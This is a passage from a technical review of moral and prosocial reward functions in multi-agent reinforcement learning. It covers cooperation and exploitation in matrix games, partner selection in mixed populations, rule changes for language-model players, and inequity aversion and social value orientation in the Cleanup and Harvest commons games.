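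The equality agent's 56–57% in the Volunteer's Dilemma stands out. Exploitation earns it 0.57 in that game, compared with 0.4 in the other two. This gives it a weaker signal to learn from, though the change in reward seems small to explain such a large difference in results.

The amount of exploration matters even for agents with an unambiguous reward. Tennant and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with a constant exploration rate of 5%, pairing each agent with another of the same type. Pairs of utilitarian agents ended up in each of the four combinations of moves in about a quarter of the runs, so one agent exploited the other in about half of them. Whichever move an agent happened to try first gained value, and the agent seldom tried the other. Deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. Defecting earns them a penalty or nothing, so an early defection isn't reinforced.

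### Opponents that do not learn

Because the fixed programs don't change their behaviour during training, they also make it easier to see what each agent has learned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned the following.

| Learning agent | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
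| Utilitarian, kindness, mixed | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Deontological | Cooperates | Defects in half the runs | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Equality | Cooperates | Defects | Defects in half the runs | Plays at random |

The selfish agent defects against tit-for-tat because it fails to learn that cooperation would earn it more reward. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 30 and constant defection only 22.

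The constant defector is the most revealing opponent in the other two games. In the Stag Hunt, it exploited the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents in every run and the deontological agent in half of them, while the selfish and equality agents protected themselves by defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish agent did the chore, earning 2 points instead of 1. The equality agent refused in every run, so each player got 1 point, when doing the chore would have given it 2 and its opponent 5.

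### Three ways to measure the outcome

Tennant and colleagues measured the results for the pair as a whole in three ways, each summed over the 10,000 moves. Joint return is the total payoff of both players. The equality measure applies the equality reward formula to each move, whatever the agents' own rewards are. The third measure, minimum return, adds up the lower of the two payoffs on each move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one move contributes these amounts:

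| Outcome | Joint return | Equality | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One exploits the other | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Joint return ranks exploitation above mutual defection, although the victim is worse off. If a utilitarian agent replaces one of two selfish agents, the pair's joint return rises from 4 to 5 per move. The remaining selfish agent's payoff rises from 2 to 4, but the utilitarian agent gets 1, compared with 2 for the agent it replaced. The equality measure separates exploitation from the other two outcomes but gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score. Minimum return ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second and exploitation last, which is probably the order most people would choose.

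In an example with neural networks from *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired an agent that always tries to raise both players' payoffs with a selfish learner using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the 3, 0, 4, 1 payoffs used earlier, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 per move and the selfish one 3.7. Their joint payoff of 4.4 was more than twice the 2 earned by a pair of PPO agents, but the cooperative agent earned less than the 1 it could get from mutual defection.

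Pairs of cooperative agents did best on all three measures in the 2023 experiments. Utilitarian agents achieved no higher joint return than deontological, kindness or mixed agents. Equality agents did worse on the equality measure than the other moral agents because they had not finished learning in some of the runs.

These totals also include the learning period. Exploration falls linearly from 1 to 0, so about half of all moves are random, which makes the differences between pairings look smaller than they are at the end of a run. Minimum return also takes the lower payoff on each move, so turn-taking scores poorly. Two players who alternately exploited each other would average 2.5 each, more than the 2 from mutual defection, but their minimum return would be 1 per move. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this in larger games by averaging each agent's return over many episodes before taking the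 lowest.

An agent's own moral reward cannot replace these measures. Tennant and colleagues found that the kindness agent earned about the same moral reward whoever it played, so a designer who monitored only that reward would not notice a selfish partner exploiting the agent.

### Testing for exploitation

Researchers should test every trained agent against selfish learners and fixed strategies, as well as against agents of its own type. The utilitarian agent would have had a perfect record if Tennant and colleagues had paired it only with other cooperative agents.

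Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, turned this kind of test into three scores:

own-kind score = the agent's payoff against a copy of itself

safety = the agent's payoff against a defector − a defector's payoff against a defector

incentive = a partner's payoff from cooperating with the agent − its payoff from defecting

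They used the game Coins, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows their scores for Coins next to the long-run scores that the same definitions produce for the 3, 1, 4, 2 Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Strategy | Dilemma: own kind | Dilemma: safety | Dilemma: incentive | Coins: own kind | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive |
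|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 3 | −1 | −1 | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocating | 3 | 0 | 1 | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The cooperative agents in Coins learned from the utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' rewards. They did very well with each other, but a partner gained 41 points by defecting against them. The reciprocating agent learned both a cooperative and a selfish policy. It tracks how much its partner has gained by defecting, and once the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly long enough to cancel the gain. It then returns to cooperation, so a persistent defector can exploit it again, which is why its safety score is below zero.

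Testing an agent against a fixed defector may miss weaknesses that a learner would find. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also froze each trained agent and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner learned to exploit the cooperative agent but cooperated with the reciprocating one, and both players earned more as a result.

Morri and colleagues had similar success when they let their agent switch between cooperating and punishing. Its joint payoff with the selfish PPO learner rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both learned from scratch. But reciprocity only works on a partner that can learn from it, and the selfish Q-learner in the 2023 experiments kept defecting against tit-for-tat. Punishment may also help less when the main difficulty is dividing up work. In a small game where two agents must clean a river so that apples will grow, the selfish learner and its partner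 earned a total of 18 when the partner always cooperated and 16 when the partner could punish. However, the results varied too much between runs for this difference to be reliable.

Language models have the same weakness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, count an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other player is uncooperative. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on their own payoffs played greedily in all their games. These models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model without such training, which cooperated too readily at a low reasoning setting.

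## Moral agents in mixed populations that choose their partners

When two agents train together, each learns against only one opponent. In a larger population, an agent meets many kinds of opponents, and what it learns depends on the whole mix. It may also be able to choose its partners. Partner choice could protect the moral agents that selfish agents exploited in two-agent training, because cooperators can avoid players with a record of betrayal. But it could also help exploiters find the easiest victims.

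### Sixteen agents and nine rewards

Tennant and colleagues studied both possibilities in mixed populations in 2024. Each population has 16 agents and trains for 30,000 episodes. In every episode, each agent takes one turn as selector. It sees the last move of each of the other 15 agents, picks one of them and plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it, with the 3, 0, 4, 1 payoffs. The chosen agent cannot refuse, so an agent that others pick often may play many games in an episode, while one that nobody picks plays only the game it starts.

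Each agent uses one neural network to choose a partner and another to choose a move. Both estimate Q-values. A table would be impractical for choosing partners, because 15 agents with two possible last moves each give 32,768 states. The playing network's only input is the partner's last move, so there are four fixed ways to play: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite. The reward from a game trains both networks of the agent that chose the partner, so a moral reward affects which partners an agent chooses as well as how it plays.

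This set-up changes whom the deontological penalty protects. In a pair, the 5-point penalty protects a partner who has just cooperated with the agent. In a population, the other player probably made its last move against a different opponent, so the penalty protects any player whose last move was to cooperate.

Nine types of agent take part. One is selfish, four are the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from the pair experiments, and the remaining four are their anti-social counterparts.

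| Anti-social type | Reward for one move | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utilitarian | Minus the sum of both payoffs | Defect |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time; otherwise 0 | Defect against a recent cooperator; otherwise either |
| Inequality | Gap between the payoffs, divided by their sum | The opposite of the partner's move |
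| Aggression | 5 for defecting; otherwise 0 | Defect |

The inequality agent is less anti-social than its label suggests. It earns the full reward of 1 whenever one player exploits the other, even when it is the one exploited, so it should cooperate with a defector.

Tennant and colleagues ran each of nine populations 20 times. Every population had eight agents of one majority type and one agent of each other type.

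### How much the populations cooperated

Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority cooperated most, at around 70% by the end. Cooperation settled at about 60% with a deontological majority and at lower, similar levels with an equality or inequality majority. It was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

The 70% cooperation in the population with a utilitarian majority is about what the agents' rewards alone would predict. Ten of the 16 agents have rewards that favour cooperation (eight utilitarian, one deontological and one kindness agent). If those ten always cooperate, the equality and inequality agents cooperate half the time and everyone else defects, the expected level is 11 in 16, or 69%. The majority therefore seems to have turned hardly any defectors into cooperators. The same calculation gives 69% for a deontological majority, so the 60% observed there is a shortfall,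 even though the deontological agents themselves learned to cooperate almost always, and sooner than any other type.

The lower payoff in each pair, averaged over an episode, was about 1.5 with a utilitarian or kindness majority and between 0.5 and 1 with a deontological majority. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so with a deontological majority the worse-off player did no better on average than if both had defected.

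### Why deontological agents chose defectors

The shortfall comes from the partners the deontological agents chose. They mostly picked the anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which then exploited them. These defectors played more games as a result, and overall cooperation fell.

The reward formula explains why the deontological agent chooses defectors. Even a fully trained agent makes 5% of its moves at random, and half of those are defections. The deontological agent is penalized 5 points for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, so it loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points per game with such a partner and nothing with one who defected last time.

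Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of all the types, but they often earned high moral reward, especially when they were in the majority. The agents that exploited them also did particularly well in that population. One of these, the anti-utilitarian agent, earns more from mutual defection (−2) than from exploiting a cooperator (−4), so it tended to select the aggression agent when its turn came, but it could not stop the deontological agents from selecting it.

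A different reward formula might prevent this. If the agent earned points for cooperating with recent cooperators, instead of losing points for betraying them, it would have a reason to seek them out. Adding the game payoff to the reward should also help, since a cooperating partner brings 3 points and a defecting one brings none. Tennant and colleagues tested neither change in these populations, but their result shows that penalizing an agent for betraying cooperators gives it no reason to look for them.

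In the population where selfish agents were the majority, they often picked the utilitarian and inequality agents as partners, as well as the deontological and kindness agents that one would expect. The inequality agent was probably popular because it cooperates with defectors.

### Which moral agents influenced selfish ones

Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations. With a utilitarian majority, they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. An equality majority had a stronger and longer-lasting effect, and the selfish agent there cooperated nearly 40% of the time.

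Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own behaviour, as they also cooperated about 40% of the time. But that frequency alone cannot be the reason, because a selfish agent earns a higher reward by defecting in any single round. A more plausible explanation is that equality agents respond to a partner's last move. They earn the most by matching the partner's next move, and the last move is their only clue to it. If they cooperate with partners who last cooperated and defect against those who last defected, a selfish agent can improve its next game by cooperating in the current one. Utilitarian and kindness agents treat all partners alike, so they offer no such incentive.

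The 40% is also an average over 20 runs of an unstable population, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection were equally common. Some runs may have had a lot of cooperation and others very little.

### Selfish agents that cooperate without a moral reward

The selfish agents' behaviour is odd given the results of *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), which used the same payoffs and a very similar selection procedure, but only selfish agents. Those agents learned to defect when matched at random, but when they could choose partners, most interactions ended in mutual cooperation after about 15,000 episodes.

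The population went through four phases. At first the agents chose partners badly and nearly all defected. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to find cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators were therefore chosen often, and some learned to defect against partners that had defected before, so exploitation began to earn less reward from about episode 5,000. Finally, tit-for-tat became the most common strategy, and defectors could find few partners to exploit.

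Retaliation was essential to this outcome, but it was not the highest-earning strategy. An agent punishes a defector by defecting itself, and other agents then avoid it because its last move was a defection. Unconditional cooperators are not avoided in this way, and for a time they earned the most while the punishers protected them.

This may be why the selfish agents in the mixed populations did not develop in the same way. Utilitarian and kindness agents do not retaliate, and deontological agents select defectors. Selfish agents always had moral agents to exploit, so they may not have faced the pressure that teaches selfish agents to cooperate. The comparison is not controlled, though, because none of the nine populations was entirely selfish.

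Moral agents could also help, according to a mathematical analysis by Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. They assume that each agent cooperates with some fixed probability at any given time, whatever its partner did before, and that two players stay together only if both cooperated. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. For an episode of two rounds, they find:

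advantage of cooperating = b × variance of the cooperation probabilities − 2c

The variance enters because a cooperator keeps good partners and replaces bad ones. Suppose half the population always cooperates and the other half never does. A player who cooperates in the first round has a cooperative partner half the time and keeps it. Otherwise it draws a new partner at random, so its next partner cooperates with probability 0.75. A player who defects always draws its next partner at random, so that partner cooperates with probability 0.5. The difference, 0.25, equals the variance in cooperation rates across the population. If everyone is equally cooperative, the variance is zero and choosing between partners has no benefit.

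The payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 correspond to b = 3 and c = 1. Even the largest possible variance, 0.25, gives 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so cooperation is not advantageous over two rounds. The condition is easier to meet in longer episodes, where good partnerships last. Agents with different moral rewards would provide the necessary variety from the start, whereas selfish agents must develop it through chance and exploration. But variety is clearly not enough by itself, since the mixed populations had plenty of it.

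### Changing the rules for language models

Partner choice is one of several rule changes that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four others in *CoopEval*, using six language-model configurations based on models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

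Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent moves. Under reputation, players change partners at random and see each new partner's record. Under mediation, players may let a third party move for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their moves. The models proposed the mediation plans and contracts themselves and voted on them.

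In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rule | All models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
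| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract works much like the penalty in a moral reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the victim more than 1 point, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A moral reward that subtracts more than 1 point from an agent's game payoff for every defection would have the same effect on that agent. Unlike the moral penalty, the contract binds both players and compensates the victim.

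The last column is the best argument for rules. Tennant and colleagues kept the share of each type fixed, so agents that earned little never disappeared. If users replaced agents that earned low payoffs, they would probably replace the deontological ones first. Similarly, in the simulation without any special rule, GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, lost out to models that defected. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection pressure increased cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also argue that moral training depends on the goodwill of the companies and users who would apply it, while their own approach works with purely selfish agents.

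Mediation requires a trustworthy mediator, and contracts require someone to enforce them. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four rules, so players may still fail to cooperate. CoopEval did not cover partner choice or models with moral training, so it does not directly compare a rule with a moral reward.

### What a moral reward adds to a rule

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave selfish Q-learners a norm called Stern Judging. Under this norm, a player earns a good reputation by cooperating with good players or defecting against bad ones. This distinguishes punishment from betrayal, which a record of last moves does not, and game theory predicts that the norm can sustain cooperation. Yet when cooperation gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up, the learners did little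 better than under a norm that ignored behaviour.

The researchers then added an "introspective" reward, the payoff an agent would get by playing against itself, which is close to the Kantian idea behind *homo moralis*. Cooperation rose, but to no more than 75%, because some agents learned to treat the "bad" label as the good one. Making a fifth of the population fixed reciprocators, which cooperate only with players in good standing, also worked, because it settled what the labels meant. When the researchers combined the two methods, 5% fixed reciprocators were enough for at least 90% cooperation. The rule had made cooperation stable once established, and the introspective reward helped selfish learners reach it.

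Whether agents need that help may depend on the learning algorithm. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports that 500 Q-learners learned to cooperate under the Stern Judging norm without any moral reward, although several other norms did not produce cooperation.

A moral reward can also conflict with a reputation rule. Under Stern Judging, an agent rewarded for kindness would lose its good reputation whenever it cooperated with a bad player. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), adding an intrinsic reward to a reputation system increased cooperation in some games but, in more competitive games, reduced it when at least half the agents were included to steer the others.

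The choice may depend on who makes it. A marketplace operator can set rules for agents whose rewards it does not control, while the developer of a single agent can usually change only the reward. For that developer, the results from mixed populations favour a reward that makes the agent respond to how others behave, although unconditional kindness is safer where a rule already protects cooperators.

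### What agents know about one another

In the mixed populations, every agent sees everyone's true last move. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, which studied 30 selfish agents. When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%, or a little above 40% if both partners learned from each selection. Letting one random bystander watch each game raised mutual cooperation above 90%. Agents therefore don't need complete information to cooperate, but they do seem to need some information about third parties.

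More information about partners can also hinder cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) found that selfish agents learned to cooperate more slowly when they saw the last five or ten moves instead of one. A longer record lets a defector tell an unconditional cooperator from a player who retaliates, which would make utilitarian and kindness agents easy to spot. When agents saw their partner's identity and only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. A defector then has to learn how to treat one chosen partner, while a cooperator chosen by many defectors must learn to resist each of them separately.

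Even an accurate record of an agent's behaviour can mislead potential partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that if only the last move counts, an agent can cooperate occasionally to attract partners and then exploit them. Reports of behaviour can also be false. In the language-model game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), other agents learn what a player did only from a public message written by that player's opponent. A deontological agent that relied on such messages could betray a cooperator without penalty whenever someone had falsely reported the cooperator as a defector.

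All the results for mixed moral populations come from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Partner choice alone might be enough for cooperation in a Stag Hunt, where a selfish agent has no reason to exploit a reliable cooperator. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, partner choice would help selfish agents find partners who will volunteer in their place.

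## Moral rewards in games with many players and shared resources

In games about shared resources, as in Gathering, no single move is labelled "defect". Keeping a river clean or leaving enough fruit on the trees takes hundreds of small actions, and whether a given action is selfish depends on the state of the resource and what the other players are doing.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Researchers mostly study this problem in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses versions in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent sees only a small area around itself. It can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 points from the score of any agent the beam hits.

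In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, which starts each episode too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river and earns no reward for cleaning, while the agents that stay behind collect the apples.

In Harvest, an apple regrows only if other apples remain close by:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per move | Average wait |
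|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 moves |
| 2 | 2% | 50 moves |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 moves |

In Harvest, taking one apple from a dense patch does little harm, but taking the last one destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. The agent picks the apple the same way in both cases, by walking onto its cell. A rule like "do not defect" therefore can't be applied until someone decides how sparse a patch must be before picking from it counts as defection. Hughes and colleagues had to alter Harvest and Cleanup to check that they were social dilemmas. They created cooperators in Harvest by blocking some agents from picking in sparse areas, and free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean.

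The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Cleaning may produce an apple many moves later, and another agent will probably eat it. Even if the cleaner gets it, an apple 100 moves away is worth only 0.37 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 1 for an apple within reach.

The utilitarian reward counts apples that others eat, but the delay remains, and the reward is also noisier. In a group of five, most changes in the total come from what the other four agents did, so an agent often receives credit for changes it did not cause. Hughes and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the group grows. They and others therefore tried rewards based on models of social preferences from economics and psychology, which describe how much people care about what others get.

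### Adding the other player's reward

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, defined it for two players as:

prosocial reward = (1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

A selfish agent has s = 0. At s = 0.5, the reward is half the utilitarian reward, so the two rank actions the same way.

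Peysakhovich and Lerer studied agents that value their partner's payoff in the Stag Hunt, where the only obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner won't cooperate. In their basic version, hunting together brings each player 2 points, and foraging brings 1 point whatever the partner does. If a player who hunts alone loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only when it expects its partner to hunt more than 75% of the time. For an agent that weights its partner's payoff equally with its own (s = 0.5), the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the agent also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone.

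They proved that raising either player's s makes a learning pair more likely to end up hunting together. If one player's s is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome the pair can settle on. A designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff may therefore want to make it prosocial. But the required s can be very high. In the example above it is 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward.

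In training, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The effect was less reliable in groups of five. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, where everyone else played only with it, made joint hunting much more likely, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where a joint project's success depended on the player who put in the least effort, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents.

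Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games where greed is a motive, as selfish agents exploited utilitarian ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Agent i, in a group of N players with payoffs r, receives:

reward = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

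Both sums run over all the other players j. The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when others are ahead of the agent, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second, weighted by β, applies when the agent is ahead, and they compare it to guilt.

The formula changes the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 as follows:

| Outcome | Game reward | With envy and guilt |
|---|---|---|
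| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | −4α |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | 4 − 4β |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 4 − 4β ≤ 3, which means β ≥ 1/4. Against a defector, defecting still earns 1, while cooperating earns at most 0. Guilt above 1/4 therefore removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but leaves the incentive to defect against a defector (fear), which makes the game a Stag Hunt. A guilty agent can defend itself against a constant defector by defecting, which a utilitarian agent never does.

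Envy makes cooperation harder here because it further lowers the agent's reward when the other player exploits it. With β = 1/2 and no envy, the agent should cooperate if the other player cooperates more than half the time. Adding envy with α = 1/2 raises that threshold to 75%.

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents eat at different moments. If they compared payoffs move by move, an agent would feel guilty about every apple, even if everyone ate the same number over the episode. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

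new total = γλ × old total + latest payoff

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast the total fades. If γλ is 0.95, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.95 one move later and 0.6 after ten moves. These amounts eventually add up to 20, so if an agent stays ahead of all the others throughout, a guilt weight of 0.05 can reduce its reward by a full point per apple. This may be why Hughes and colleagues had their best results with a guilt weight of 0.05, far below the 1/4 needed in the matrix game. Their best envy weight was 5.

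In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt improved results slightly and envy improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined those who picked too much. The group lost many points to the fines themselves.

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly agents learn the right behaviour from each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning shrinks its lead, since it lets others eat. In Harvest, which agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, so guilt is a poor signal of whether an agent is picking sustainably, whereas a fine penalises the agent that overpicks at the right moment.

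When they tested this by delaying the penalties, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. This is good evidence that inequity aversion works largely by easing credit assignment, since it gives an agent an immediate reason to avoid actions whose harm comes much later.

Hughes and colleagues report two weaknesses in their method. Guilty agents are easy to exploit in Cleanup, so most of the group must be guilty for cooperation to last. Envy can also be purely destructive. In a small two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained none.

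### Aiming for a share

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, based their reward on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people like to divide gains between themselves and others. It expresses the division as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

reward = own reward − w × |target angle − angle|

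The weight w sets how much the division matters. A target of 0° favors the agent getting everything, 45° favors an equal split, and 90° favors the others getting everything. If an agent earns 3 while the others average 1, the angle is 18°, so an agent with a 45° target would lose reward. The angle depends only on the ratio of the others' average to the agent's own earnings, so it is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100.

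McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows some results for Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
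|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents rewarded for an equal split almost completely failed in Cleanup, probably because a group in which nobody has any apples is already equal. Agents with a 90° target, which favors reward going to others, collected far more apples, but the apples went to a few of them. Someone still had to eat the apples for the group to earn any reward, so most agents worked and a minority specialized in eating.

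In the mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river before the apples ran out. In Harvest, they more often left the last apple in a patch and stayed farther from other agents, which spread harvesting over more patches.

McKee and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed populations to diversity. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The mixed populations may have done well only because their average target was less than fully altruistic. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median agent's return in Harvest when the mean target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

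### Who does the cleaning

Agents often split into workers and eaters, and a high total reward can hide this. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup where cleaning attempts failed half the time. In all ten runs with a utilitarian reward, one agent cleaned while the other only ate, whereas with inequity aversion both agents cleaned in two runs.

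Their own reward combines altruism and fairness in one formula:

reward = (a × ownᵖ + (1 − a) × otherᵖ)^(1/p)

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower p penalizes inequality more. When a = 1/2 and p = 1, the formula is a plain average, so payoffs of 4 and 0 are worth the same as 2 and 2. Lowering p to 1/2 keeps the value of 2 and 2 at 2 but reduces the value of 4 and 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to each agent's future rewards instead of its past ones. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs, and the pairs collected about 70% more than the utilitarian pairs.

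Sharing the work raised the total in that game, but it does not always do so. Mohamed and colleagues retested the social preferences in 2026. In five-player Cleanup, the group with the highest total collected 1,530 apples per episode, using a reward that added the other agents' average outcome to each agent's own. The two poorest agents in that group did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. A group using a modified form of inequity aversion collected about 12% less, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

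Agents could also take turns. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated search for ways to play ten-player Cleanup found duty rotation and assigned roles. However, the search optimized the play of all agents together, so a selfish agent might well skip its turn.

Learning to take turns is harder. Mohamed and colleagues also used a game in which some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that the others can leave a room. In every successful group, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. A record of past earnings spread the losses more evenly, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the possible total, because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

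### Later tests of inequity aversion

The same experiments revealed a flaw in the guilt penalty. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. When the guilt weight was high, agents in Cleanup stopped eating altogether. To correct this, the modified version adds an estimate of what each agent is likely to earn next. This worked when agents could see the whole map, but when they saw only part of it, the estimates were misleading and cooperation collapsed.

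Envy did much worse than in the 2018 experiments by Hughes and colleagues. In a seven-player Harvest game, agents with inequity aversion and full knowledge of one another's rewards either almost stopped picking apples or fired at one another, and their total reward averaged −1,935. Hughes and colleagues also saw heavy losses from fines, but their groups still came out ahead. The benefit of envy in Harvest therefore seems to depend on details such as the penalty weights and the number of players.

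Inequity aversion and social value orientation also assume that a gap in earnings reflects a difference in behaviour. Demir and colleagues tested this assumption with ten agents in Harvest. Five earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. With social value orientation, they attacked the high earners, because temporarily removing one from the game narrowed the gap. Measuring each agent against its own range of rewards, the remedy described earlier, largely solved both problems. Demir and colleagues also gave a larger social penalty to agents with more power over others, such as those with a wider beam.

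A moral reward can also compare what agents contribute instead of what they earn. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), an agent loses reward when its reputation is worse than its peers' and, to a lesser extent, when others free-ride on its efforts. This avoids treating an agent that cleans as a victim of inequality, but the designer must again specify which actions count as a contribution.

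### Virtues in a commons

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave agents character traits that change with experience. His 100 agents live on an island and must cross bridges to find food. They can fall into the water and can drown if no other agent rescues them. They can also starve, but they can ask each other for food or for directions to it.

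Each agent has three virtues, each a number from −1 to +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. An agent shares food if its generosity is above 0 and tells the truth if its honesty is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1.

The rescue rule fits Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes. A second random number decides whether the rescue succeeds, and if it fails, both agents drown. If all values of this number are equally likely, an attempt leads to an average of 1 + c deaths, where c is the strength of the current, compared with one death if no rescue is attempted. Rescues therefore save lives on average only when c is below 0, so the best value for courage is 0, midway between cowardice and recklessness.

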